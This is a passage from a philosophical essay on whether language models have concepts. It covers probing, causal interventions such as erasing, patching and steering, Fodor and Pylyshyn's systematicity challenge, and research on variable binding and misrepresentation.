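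Freeborn thinks that unification typically requires a strong preference for simpler solutions and a regularity that the network can discover. Modular arithmetic has a perfect regularity. Knowledge about bridges is less tidy, and the pressure to unify it probably varies from one bridge to another. Beckmann and Queloz likewise expect shared structures and shallow shortcuts to coexist in the same model. A model gains a lot by connecting the vast number of texts and photographs in which the Golden Gate Bridge appears, but much less by connecting the few documents that mention a village bridge. Even if the model can answer questions about the village bridge, the evidence about the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show whether it has a single structure for the village one.

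## Whether the network uses the structure or only carries the information

A single structure could respond to every name and photograph of a bridge and still have no effect on what the model writes. A probe can't rule this out, because it is not part of the network. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

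### A property the network carries but ignores

Suppose a small network chooses between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The keys". It has two activation values. The first, *h*₁, is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, *h*₂, is 1 if the subject's last letter is "s" and −1 if it isn't. The network computes the score 2*h*₁ and uses the logistic function to convert it into the probability of writing "are".

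| Openings | Activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys, The dogs, The cups | (1, 1) | 0.88 |
| The children | (1, −1) | 0.88 |
| The key, The dog, The cup | (−1, −1) | 0.12 |
| The bus | (−1, 1) | 0.12 |

The last letter predicts the right verb for six of the eight openings, and a linear probe can read the last letter from *h*₂ without a mistake. But the score does not depend on *h*₂, so the network would choose the same verbs if *h*₂ were always zero.

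A real network is likely to carry some information it doesn't use. The residual stream is a running total, so information about a token can persist through the whole model unless some layer cancels it. Information can also be computed too late to affect the output. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a study in which Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then. A probe might find the board state in the later layers, but the model can't have used it to compute a move it had already computed.

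A powerful probe may also extract information that the network couldn't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where one person's success in following the clues doesn't show that someone less clever could follow them. This is why researchers prefer small, linear probes. If a simple probe can extract the information, the network probably can too, though it may not use it.

Sometimes a probe detects a different property from the one it was trained to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time, but on negated versions of the same statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases below chance. The probes had probably learned something that was merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

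### Three accounts of what use requires

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas common among philosophers into tests for language models. In Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

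She measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. Half the subjects in the table end in "s", so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the last letter. Knowing *h*₂ removes all of it. Knowing *h*₁ removes about 0.19 bits, because three of the four plurals end in "s" and only one of the four singulars does. Both values therefore carry information about the last letter, and a criterion based on information alone would be very easy to meet.

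Use is harder to establish. Harding proposes that a system uses its information about a property if removing that information, and changing nothing else, would make the system's output worse in the expected way. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers of a network decode information, so she uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might. An intervention *a* removes information about *Z* if, for every plausible and successful probe *g*,

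*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)).

Every such probe therefore gives less certain predictions. To check that nothing else has changed, researchers train probes for other properties and confirm that these probes' predictions stay about the same.

This control matters because one set of activations can carry information about several properties. In Harding's example, the model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [gap] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But they may also have scrambled the model's information about the sentence's grammatical structure, in which case the result would not show that the model was using grammatical number.

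The phrase "in the expected way" excludes another kind of false positive. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the model uses grammatical number, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 per cent each. If the intervention instead produces "was" at 99 per cent and "were" at 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

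Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so they support claims such as "the model represents number when it chooses verbs". Yetman thinks this is too narrow. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one journey. He proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. By "robust" he means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because its owner does nothing that depends on this information. Yetman's broader version suits claims about concepts better, because people expect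 a concept to be useful in more than one task.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) reaches a similar requirement by considering structures that mirror something outside the system. Each place cell in a rat's brain is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain searches these connections for the shortest route to a goal. If those models are right, the match between cells and places helps explain how the rat reaches the goal.

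Language models contain such matches too. Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between a model's activations for colour words modestly match the similarities between the colours. Williams warns against concluding from this that the model represents colours. Matches between structures are so common that this one could be a coincidence. Alternatively, the activations might match some other structure that resembles the structure of the colours, such as the way people use colour words. That other structure could then explain the model's success, much as number explains the choice of verb in the toy network while the last letter only correlates with it. Williams requires that the system exploit the match in a way that explains its success at a task. He takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text exploit matches with things in the world in this way.

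Yetman disagrees that a representation must help the system succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to deny that they have a map. If he is right, researchers who erase a representation should check for better performance as well as worse, since a system that misuses a representation may do better without it. The disagreement should seldom matter for a trained network, because training favours structures that improve its predictions.

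### What erasing, patching and steering can show

We already know that the toy network uses number and ignores the last letter, so it is useful for comparing causal tests. The table shows the effect of several interventions on "The key".

| Intervention | New activation | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | 0.12 |
| Erase the last letter | (−1, 0) | 0.12 |
| Erase the number | (0, −1) | 0.50 |
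| Patch in the activation for "The bus" | (−1, 1) | 0.12 |
| Patch in the activation for "The children" | (1, −1) | 0.88 |
| Steer towards a final "s" | (1, 3) | 0.88 |

Erasing gives the right answer here only because we knew which value to erase. In a real network, information about a property may lie along many directions. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method called iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear probe for the property, remove the part of each activation that the probe relies on, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe succeeds. If the model's performance gets worse, they infer that the model was using the property.

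This method can mislead researchers when properties are correlated. In the toy network, the first probe for the last letter relies on *h*₂, and removing *h*₂ has no effect on the verb. But a second probe can still guess the last letter from *h*₁ and be right for six of the eight openings. If the researchers go on to remove *h*₁ as well, the network will give "is" and "are" equal probability, and they will wrongly conclude that it was using the last letter. They can avoid this by testing on a set where the last letter doesn't predict whether the noun is singular or plural, with as many openings like "The children" and "The bus" as like "The keys" and "The key". Harding recommends this kind of test for correlated properties.

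In 2022 Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT, a 2018 model that is small by current standards, uses grammatical number to make verbs agree with their subjects. They erased linear information about number from the model's activations and concluded that BERT relies on this information, and that it encodes number differently for nouns and for verbs. A network can therefore use number throughout a sentence without having a single structure for it.

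A network may use a structure even if erasing it has no effect, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere, as with ResNet's many airplane detectors. Researchers should therefore remove suspected duplicates one at a time and then together.

Patching, which Dumas and colleagues used on translation prompts, copies activations from one input into another and doesn't require a probe. If one component's activations from "The capital of France is" make the model write "Paris" after "The capital of Germany is", that component carries something that affects the answer. The result doesn't show which of the many differences between the two inputs was responsible, so its interpretation depends on how the inputs were chosen. Patching "The keys" into "The key" would change the toy network's verb, but those openings differ in both number and the final "s". For the toy network, "The children"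 differs from "The key" only in number, and "The bus" only in the final "s", so patching each into "The key" shows which difference the network uses.

Steering is the least reliable of the three tests in this example. To steer towards a final "s", researchers might use the difference between the average activations with and without one, which is (0.5, 1) − (−0.5, −1) = (1, 2). Adding this vector twice to "The key" gives (1, 3), and the network writes "are". The verb changes because the vector also changes the grammatical number, since most subjects that end in "s" are plural, but the researchers might wrongly conclude that the last letter influences the verb. Harding's control would reveal the mistake, because a probe for number would now classify "The key" as plural.

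Steering also gave disappointing results in a larger comparison of methods. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well different methods make Google's Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by training the model further. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive. These features were also worse at detecting concepts in text than a difference between two averages, the same simple calculation that produced the vector (1, 2).

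These results count against sparse autoencoders as tools more than against the idea that models have concepts. A prompt can work well because the model uses a structure that the dictionary has missed. The way researchers choose features may also be part of the problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued later in 2025 that features that respond to a concept in the input often don't produce it in the output. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

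### Whether the intervention creates the effect

In all these tests, and especially in steering, a large intervention can push activations far outside their normal range, as when Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. The network's response may then show how it behaves when disturbed rather than how it normally works.

A small change to the toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose the next layer also has a neuron that adds max(0, *h*₂ − 3) to the score. For ordinary openings *h*₂ is never above 1, so the neuron adds nothing and the last letter still has no effect on the score. But if researchers increase *h*₂ by 8 for "The key", it becomes 7 and the neuron adds 4. This raises the score from −2 to 2 and the probability of "are" from 0.12 to 0.88. This time the vector doesn't affect number at all, and the effect occurs only when someone intervenes.

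Harding suggests using the smallest intervention that removes or alters the information. In the example, the effect disappears once *h*₂ is 3 or less. Researchers can also compare the intervention with a random one of the same size. Elazar and colleagues did this by removing random directions from a model's activations as well as the ones that carried the property. This is a fairly weak control, because later layers may be insensitive to most random directions. Patching reduces the problem further because the values come from real inputs, but a mixture of activations from two sentences may still be one the network would never produce by itself.

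The kind of effect matters as well as the size of the intervention. When researchers altered the board state encoded in Othello-GPT's activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Merely disturbing the network would be very unlikely to produce the right moves for that particular position. Improved performance is also hard to explain as damage to the network. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations related to subject–verb agreement, and modifying them made a model better at agreement.

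Together these replies answer the objection for experiments that use modest interventions and find specific effects, but not for a demonstration in which a single extreme intervention makes a model talk about the expected topic.

### Why use is not enough

Most substantive attributions of a concept explain what a system can do by some internal structure, and a structure with no causal role can't explain that. If researchers found that the structure they had identified as a model's concept of a dog had no effect on any task, they should withdraw the claim. The structure need not be active in every task. Yetman points out that a sculpture can represent someone in a gallery and play no representational role when a person uses it as a weapon. A model's concept of dogs might similarly do nothing while the model completes a sentence about tax. An attribution that only credits the model with another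 ability, such as drawing inferences about dogs, doesn't depend on any particular structure.

But a network can use a structure that represents something other than what the task suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Removing such a model's information about fingers would make it worse at recognising fish, so the information would pass a test for use, but it isn't a concept of fish. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found that when BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence contained only words from the first. This rule worked on common test sets but failed on sentences they designed to expose it.

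Even a structure that represents exactly what its label says may not be a concept. Image classifiers have units that detect edges, which they need to recognise dogs, airplanes and almost everything else. These units carry information about edges, the network uses that information, and erasing the units would damage its performance in predictable ways. But an edge detector responds only to a contrast between neighbouring parts of an image, and the network may have no way to connect that contrast with the word "edge" or to draw any conclusion about edges as such. Yetman leaves open whether the representations he describes are concepts, which is reasonable given cases like the edge detector. If causal use were enough, every structure that supports a capacity would count as a concept, and "concept" would again mean only whatever makes the capacity possible.

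## Whether concepts can be recombined in new thoughts

Many philosophers hold that a representation is a concept only if its owner can combine it with other representations to form new thoughts. An edge detector in an image classifier doesn't meet this requirement. It affects how the classifier sorts photographs, but the classifier can't use it to think that an edge is curved or that one edge is longer than another. The best-known versions of the requirement are Gareth Evans's and Jerry Fodor's, and in 2022 two computer scientists turned Fodor's version into a set of tests for neural networks.

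### Why concepts should be reusable

The argument starts from the premise that thoughts have parts. Sue's belief that Dave is taller than Cathy, for example, has parts that stand for Dave, Cathy and being taller.

The next premise is that anyone who can think some thoughts can also think rearrangements of them. If Sue can think that Dave is taller than Cathy, she can think that Cathy is taller than Dave, even if she knows it is false. We don't meet people who understand "Dave introduced Cathy to Ben" but not "Cathy introduced Ben to Dave", unless they memorized their sentences from a phrase book.

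According to the last premise, the best explanation for this pattern is that people use the same parts in each thought. If Sue had a separate ability for each thought, it would be a coincidence that she always had both. A concept is one of these parts, so a representation that works in only one thought is not a concept. Fodor acknowledged that the argument for shared parts is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it.

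Evans stated his version, the generality constraint, in 1982. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G that they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every *b* they can think about. Suppose a thinker has concepts of 100 things and 100 properties. These combine into 10,000 possible thoughts of this form, and Evans's official version requires a thinker who can think one of them to be able to think all of them.

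Evans made an exception for combinations that don't fit together, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number. Some philosophers reject the exception. Anyone who accepted that Caesar is a prime number could infer that a prime number crossed the Rubicon, so the sentence has logical consequences and arguably expresses a thought.

Evans made recombination a condition that any theory of thought must meet, whereas Fodor treated it as an observed fact about people that needs an explanation. Evans took concepts to be abilities and Fodor took them to be symbols, but on either view they must be reusable.

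### How much recombination to require

In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau point out that Evans's statement leaves three things open: what counts as being able to think a thought, what thinking it involves, and how many of the other combinations the thinker must be able to think. Strict answers to all three would exclude ordinary people, and Evans conceded that human thought may only approximate the constraint. Lenient answers to all three make the constraint trivial. For example, if one further combination is enough, a system that only repeats two fixed sentences with a word in common might pass.

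They use this to criticise Fodor, who inferred from people's ability to recombine thoughts that the content of a thought depends on the contents of its parts. His conclusion follows only if grasping a thought includes knowing what would make it true. Most readers know what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true, but out of context they have no idea what would make "The health care bill passed Obama" true. They can only see that it is grammatical. So if grasping a thought requires knowing what would make it true, people often fail to recombine thoughts, and if it requires less, Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow.

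Fodor could restrict his claim to combinations that make sense, since people can think a vast number of those, and that still needs explaining. Clapp and Duhau reply that he would first have to say which combinations make sense without relying on which ones people can think. The same problem arises for neural networks. Researchers need to decide which combinations count before they test a model, because if they decide after seeing which ones it can handle, the model can't fail. *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weak version of the constraint over Evans's strong one.

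### Animals that recombine within one domain

Some animals seem to recombine representations, but only within a single subject. A bird that hides food must remember what it hid and where. If it can remember worms by the fence and nuts by the tree, it can presumably also remember nuts by the fence and worms by the tree. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, and a bee can combine many directions with many distances. But nothing suggests that the bird can combine its representation of worms with any representation it has of other birds' ranks, or that the bee can think that one bee is larger than another.

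Such animals fail Evans's official version if they have representations from several domains that they can't combine. They may well pass the weaker version that Peter Carruthers defends, which requires only some of the combinations. On that version, the bird can have a concept of worms even if it can't use that concept in most of the thoughts that people have about worms. A report that an animal or a network "has the concept" should therefore specify the range of thoughts in which it can use the concept.

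Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, distinguishes the requirement that a creature can recombine concepts from the further requirement that it can think a thought independently of any particular stimulus. A system might meet either requirement without the other. An image classifier could represent every combination of shape and colour, but each only while processing a picture that shows it. A person who has memorised a motto in a foreign language can recall it at any time without being able to use any of its words in other sentences.

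The bird does better than the classifier on Camp's requirement, because it acts on food it can't currently see. The bee is a harder case, because its behaviour gives little evidence that it can represent a location without a specific prompt. It dances after a trip to the food, and other bees fly out after following a dance.

The philosopher Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts must be independent of the stimulus. He argues that concepts are representations of a certain kind and that having them requires no particular mental ability. He also holds that the representations people use to perceive objects have conceptual structure and develop before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, a creature that fails to recombine concepts might still have them but be limited in what it can do with them.

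A language model needs an input to compute anything, but it can write about things the input doesn't mention. If asked for famous landmarks, for example, it might write about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model therefore has some independence from the stimulus, but less than a person who starts thinking about the bridge for no apparent reason.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks

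In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used recombination to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They used the term "systematicity" for the way the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains the argument with a symbolic system that represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*). The formula contains a symbol for introducing and one for each person, so a system that can write it also has the symbols it needs to write *I*(*b*, *a*, *c*). The system can also replace *a* with a variable to infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and the same operation works on any formula of that form. A neural network might instead represent the whole sentence by a pattern of activations that has no separate part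 for Ann. Such a network is not guaranteed to be able to represent the rearranged sentence or draw the corresponding inference.

Adding up the activations for the words would not solve the problem. Suppose a network represents Dave as (1, 2) and Cathy as (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) whether Dave is taller than Cathy or Cathy is taller than Dave. The network also has to bind each person to a role. It could reserve the first two numbers for the taller person and the last two for the shorter. "Dave is taller than Cathy" would then be (1, 2, 3, 1), and the reverse would be (3, 1, 1, 2). This is a simple case of a method Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, in which a network multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills it. Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed explaining but denied that only a symbolic system could explain it.

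Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbolic systems have the same problem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example of a machine that computes over symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Its programmer could add a rule that only "John" may come first, so the machine could write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Having reusable symbols therefore doesn't guarantee systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a rule makes the system more complicated and would need a special reason, whereas the systematic version needs no extra rule. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from what is possible to what is simplest, and training might also make some solutions simpler than others for a neural network.

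Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could *implement* a symbolic system, as a computer chip does. But they did not say how to tell whether a particular network had done so.

### A theory of concepts as a set of unit tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tried to supply that missing test. Programmers use unit tests to check that software meets its specification, and Lovering and Pavlick took their specification from five conditions that Fodor set out in a 1998 book.

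| Fodor's condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Concepts are particular items in the mind that act as causes and effects | Causality |
| Concepts apply to things in the world | Groundedness |
| Concepts are parts of thoughts and of one another | Reusability and modularity |
| People learn many of their concepts | None, since few dispute that networks learn |
| Different people can have the same concept | Groundedness |

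The training set contained generated images in 18 classes, each with an invented name. Every class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Each class had 1,000 training images.

Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks. Three had already learned from large collections of images, one from the labelled images in ImageNet and two, both versions of CLIP, from images with captions. The other two started from random weights and learned only from the new images. For each network, they trained one linear probe to name the class and others to detect the layout, shape and outline. They removed a property with one round of iterative nullspace projection, the erasing method described earlier.

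The groundedness test checks whether a system names images correctly when they differ only in a relevant property. The networks were right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, 99 per cent of the training images in each class had the same colour, so a network could have learned to rely on colour. When the colours no longer matched the classes, the three pretrained networks were still right about 75 per cent of the time. On the original task, the most common answer among 150 human participants matched the intended name only 63 per cent of the time, mainly because clean and fuzzy outlines looked alike. Lovering and Pavlick reasonably treat this as a difference in perception, since someone can mistake a skunk for a cat and still have the concept of a cat.

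The reusability test is closest to the argument from recombination. The researchers trained a probe to recognise layouts using only some classes, then tested it on classes with other combinations of shape and outline. If a network represented "vertical" differently for ovals and rectangles, a probe trained on ovals would fail on rectangles. In the hardest version, where the probe saw each layout in only one class during training, it was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It did better when trained on all but a few classes. This suggests the networks represented each property in much the same way across combinations.

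If a network's representations are modular, removing one property should leave the others intact, just as deleting "John" from "John loves Mary" leaves "loves Mary". After Lovering and Pavlick removed layout, the layout probe's accuracy fell to around chance or below, while the probes for shape and outline mostly stayed above their pass mark of 75 per cent. The results were less consistent when they had trained the probes and the erasing method on fewer classes.

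All five networks failed the causality test. Erasing the information about layout should have made the system confuse classes that differ only in layout, while leaving it able to tell apart classes that differ in shape. But it still distinguished layouts far above chance. More rounds of erasing damaged its ability to distinguish every property, including those the researchers had tried to preserve.

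A system can pass the modularity test and fail this one. Suppose a network has two activation values that both carry the layout, but the layout probe reads only the first and the part that names classes reads only the second. Erasing the first value makes the probe fail, so the layout seems to have been removed, but the names don't change. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that the part of their system that chose names used different information from the part that detected properties. One possibility they considered is that the networks also had a separate representation for each whole combination, such as "horizontal oval", and used that to choose the name.

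They looked for evidence that the networks built these combinations from their parts in earlier layers. If so, errors about the parts should cause errors about the whole. For example, if a layer identified each of the three properties correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it should identify the class correctly about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In most networks, the accuracy for the whole was close to the figure predicted this way. But until the final layer, errors about the parts and errors about the whole mostly occurred on different images. That could mean the parts don't affect the whole, or that both probes were guessing on difficult images and guessed differently.

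The failed causality test therefore counts against the networks only to the extent that the erasing method worked. The method removed one direction at a time, could remove only linear information, and acted mainly on the networks' final output. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledged this and suggested trying newer methods. Passing all four tests also wouldn't be enough for Fodor. A horizontal oval is the same thing whichever property is named first, so these images can't show whether a network distinguishes Dave being taller than Cathy from Cathy being taller than Dave.

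### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Many later studies have tested whether networks behave systematically. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) warn in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that this is different from testing whether their representations are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's concern. They grade behaviour on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this in sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires it to handle words in grammatical positions where they did not appear in training, as when someone who has only heard "Mary" as a subject understands it as an object.

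Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks test only the weaker grades. The strong grade is also hard to test for in a large pretrained model, because researchers usually can't check every position in which a word appeared in training. A model can also fail a test because of the format of the answers. When researchers revised the COGS benchmark by changing the answers' format but not their meaning, the same models did much better on new sentence structures.

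One of their examples resembles Lovering and Pavlick's causality result. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems generated from hidden variables. They could decode the variables from its activations, but the network didn't use them on new kinds of combination, and failed. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer on a large family of miniature languages. Each prompt paired invented words and phrases with their meanings, which were rows of coloured discs, and asked for the meaning of a new phrase. The network had to work out the language from the prompt alone. Goodale and Mascarenhas make two objections, one about what the challenge was and one about how systematic the network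 is.

Goodale and Mascarenhas first object that systematic behaviour alone would not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store all four in a list and behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every such mind has all four sentences and none has just three. Analysing the sentences into *a*, *b* and *R* does explain it. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted that kind of explanation, and Lake and Baroni's training method does not provide one.

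They are right about the 1988 argument, but it concerns why human minds in general are systematic. Finding out whether a particular network has a reusable concept doesn't require such a general explanation. If researchers find separate parts for *a*, *b* and *R* in one network, and show that it uses them in all four sentences, that is good evidence that this network has reusable concepts, even if nobody can explain why other networks would too.

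Their second objection bears more directly on concepts, because they tested the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. In one of its languages, "thrice" repeats a disc three times, "*x* surround *y*" puts *x* on both sides of *y*, and "*x* after *y*" puts *y* first. With "red" and "blue" standing in for the invented colour words, "red surround blue after blue thrice" produces blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The prompt showed one colour word only on its own, so the network had to use it in phrases for the first time.

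The network succeeded on one phrase of this form that used the same new colour three times. On the version above, where the new colour was blue, its accuracy varied when other colours took blue's place. It was right 62 per cent of the time with green and 16 per cent with yellow. When the researchers shuffled the order of the examples in the prompt, these figures rose to 73 and 41 per cent. A system that simply put the new colour in the right slot should be equally accurate whichever colour it was. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

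It also failed on rules that repeat a disc once or nine times, although its training included rules for two to eight repetitions. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules for four repetitions, it couldn't reliably learn that rule either, although it had learned rules for three and five. They did not run these tests on people, but they strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems likely for the missing rule.

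These results show that this network falls well short of systematic behaviour, even on its own task. They are weaker evidence about neural networks in general, since the network was small and specialised. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention only one large language model, GPT-4 from 2023, which scored 58 per cent in Lake and Baroni's own tests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also argues that networks still lack human-like systematicity.

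### Variable binding in transformers

The strongest reply comes from research on variable binding, the ability to assign a value to a name and retrieve it later. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs with lines like these:

b = 8, q = b, z = q.

If the last line of the program asks for *z*, the network has to trace *z* to *q*, *q* to *b* and *b* to 8. Each program had 17 lines, including other chains of assignments that the network had to ignore, and the answer was up to four steps away. The order of the variables matters, unlike the order of the properties in Lovering and Pavlick's images, because "q = b" and "b = q" are different assignments.

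The network learned in three stages. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Then it learned to give the number from the first line or sometimes the second, which was right 56 per cent of the time because long chains tended to start there. Finally it learned to trace the chains, and its accuracy on programs it had never seen rose above 99.9 per cent.

Wu and colleagues then tested how it did this. They found 10 directions in its activations that carried the digits and 26 that carried the names of the variables. They replaced the values along these directions with values from another program that differed in a digit or a variable, rather than erasing them. The network then gave the predicted answer 92 per cent of the time for digits and 87 per cent for variables. This is the kind of causal evidence that Lovering and Pavlick couldn't find, and because the new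 values came from real programs, damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. One attention head also helped with both the second and the third step of a chain, so part of the network was reusable across steps.

The network became only partly systematic. It still copied the number from the first line when the answer was there, and traced chains only when this shortcut would fail. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, with the same 26 letters and chains of at most four steps. The results therefore support recombination at the weaker end of Hadley's scale, and don't show whether the network could follow a chain of five steps.

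Still, these results count against Goodale and Mascarenhas's broad conclusion that networks without special built-in constraints don't behave systematically. This network had a standard design and behaved systematically, with almost no errors, on a large range of new programs. It also suggests that systematicity can come from the task a network learns. The same network was unsystematic early in training, so its design didn't guarantee the result. But the shortcut failed on nearly half the programs, so training favored a general method. Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer, correctly, that a different task might have produced an unsystematic network. We still don't know whether people are systematic because of how their minds are built or because of what they have to learn.

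Language models trained on ordinary text provide related evidence. Feng and Steinhardt found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families mark which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a matching vector to both. When a text gives two people and their cities, for example, one vector would link the first person to the first city and another the second person to the second. Feng and Steinhardt could transfer these vectors from one task to another, which suggests a general mechanism. Vegner and colleagues point out that the sentences in these experiments can't be reversed, because a city can't live in a person. The experiments therefore reveal a mechanism that could support systematicity, but they don't test for systematicity itself.

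*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that activations in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, also group by variable, regardless of the surrounding program. The evidence is a picture of 30 dimensions that a probe had selected because they best predicted the variable, so some grouping was expected. The picture also doesn't show that the model uses this grouping.

Researchers could apply the swapping method to ordinary concepts. For instance, they could give a model a passage in which the Golden Gate Bridge is older than an invented bridge, swap the model's representations of the two bridges, and ask which is older, which is longer and which a visitor crossed first. If every answer changed to fit the swap, and this also held for new relations and new bridges, the model would be using its representation of the bridge as a reusable part. Shea would require more, because he gives a special role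 to combining concepts in working memory.

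## Whether the system can apply a concept wrongly and correct itself

Many philosophers hold that a system has a concept only if it could apply that concept wrongly, because a thought can be false only if its parts stand for something definite, so that the world can fail to match it. For example, someone who can recombine her concepts can think, falsely, that the Golden Gate Bridge is older than the Brooklyn Bridge.

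Suppose a feature in an image classifier is active on photographs of dogs, but also on a photograph of a fox at dusk. This is a mistake if the feature represents dogs, but not if it represents dogs and foxes at dusk. If a feature represents whatever activates it, we can explain away every apparent error in this way. The feature would then be correct whenever it was active, and we would have no reason to say that it represents dogs in particular. This is why Harding's criteria include the possibility of misrepresentation. To count the fox as an error, we need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend only on what activates the feature.

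### Where the standard could come from

The people who interpret a network can supply the standard for what counts as an error. Researchers who label a feature "dog" will count it as an error when the feature activates on a fox. If they change the label to "furry animal", the same activation is no longer an error, although nothing in the network has changed. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes a similar view of the text that models write. It argues that many expressions have several possible interpretations, and that a speaker's intentions determine which one is correct. On this view, language models lack such intentions, so nothing about the model makes one interpretation of its words the correct one.

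A function can also set a standard. A heart that stops has failed, whatever anyone thinks about it, because its function is to pump blood. Similarly, natural selection kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they carry information about edges, so such a neuron misrepresents when it is active and there is no edge. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies this idea to language models. The final version of the paper (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

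Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that most people can think about enriched uranium, despite having had no contact with it, because they have learned about it from others. A model trained only on text has had no contact with uranium either, but it can pick up the information that people put into their texts when they write about the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, to show that a model's states have the right function. In a later summary of their argument, they explain that if this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves the internal states that help produce them, and that these states help because they carry information about how things are. The two also suggest, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may be enough to give states the right function in restricted domains such as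 board games.

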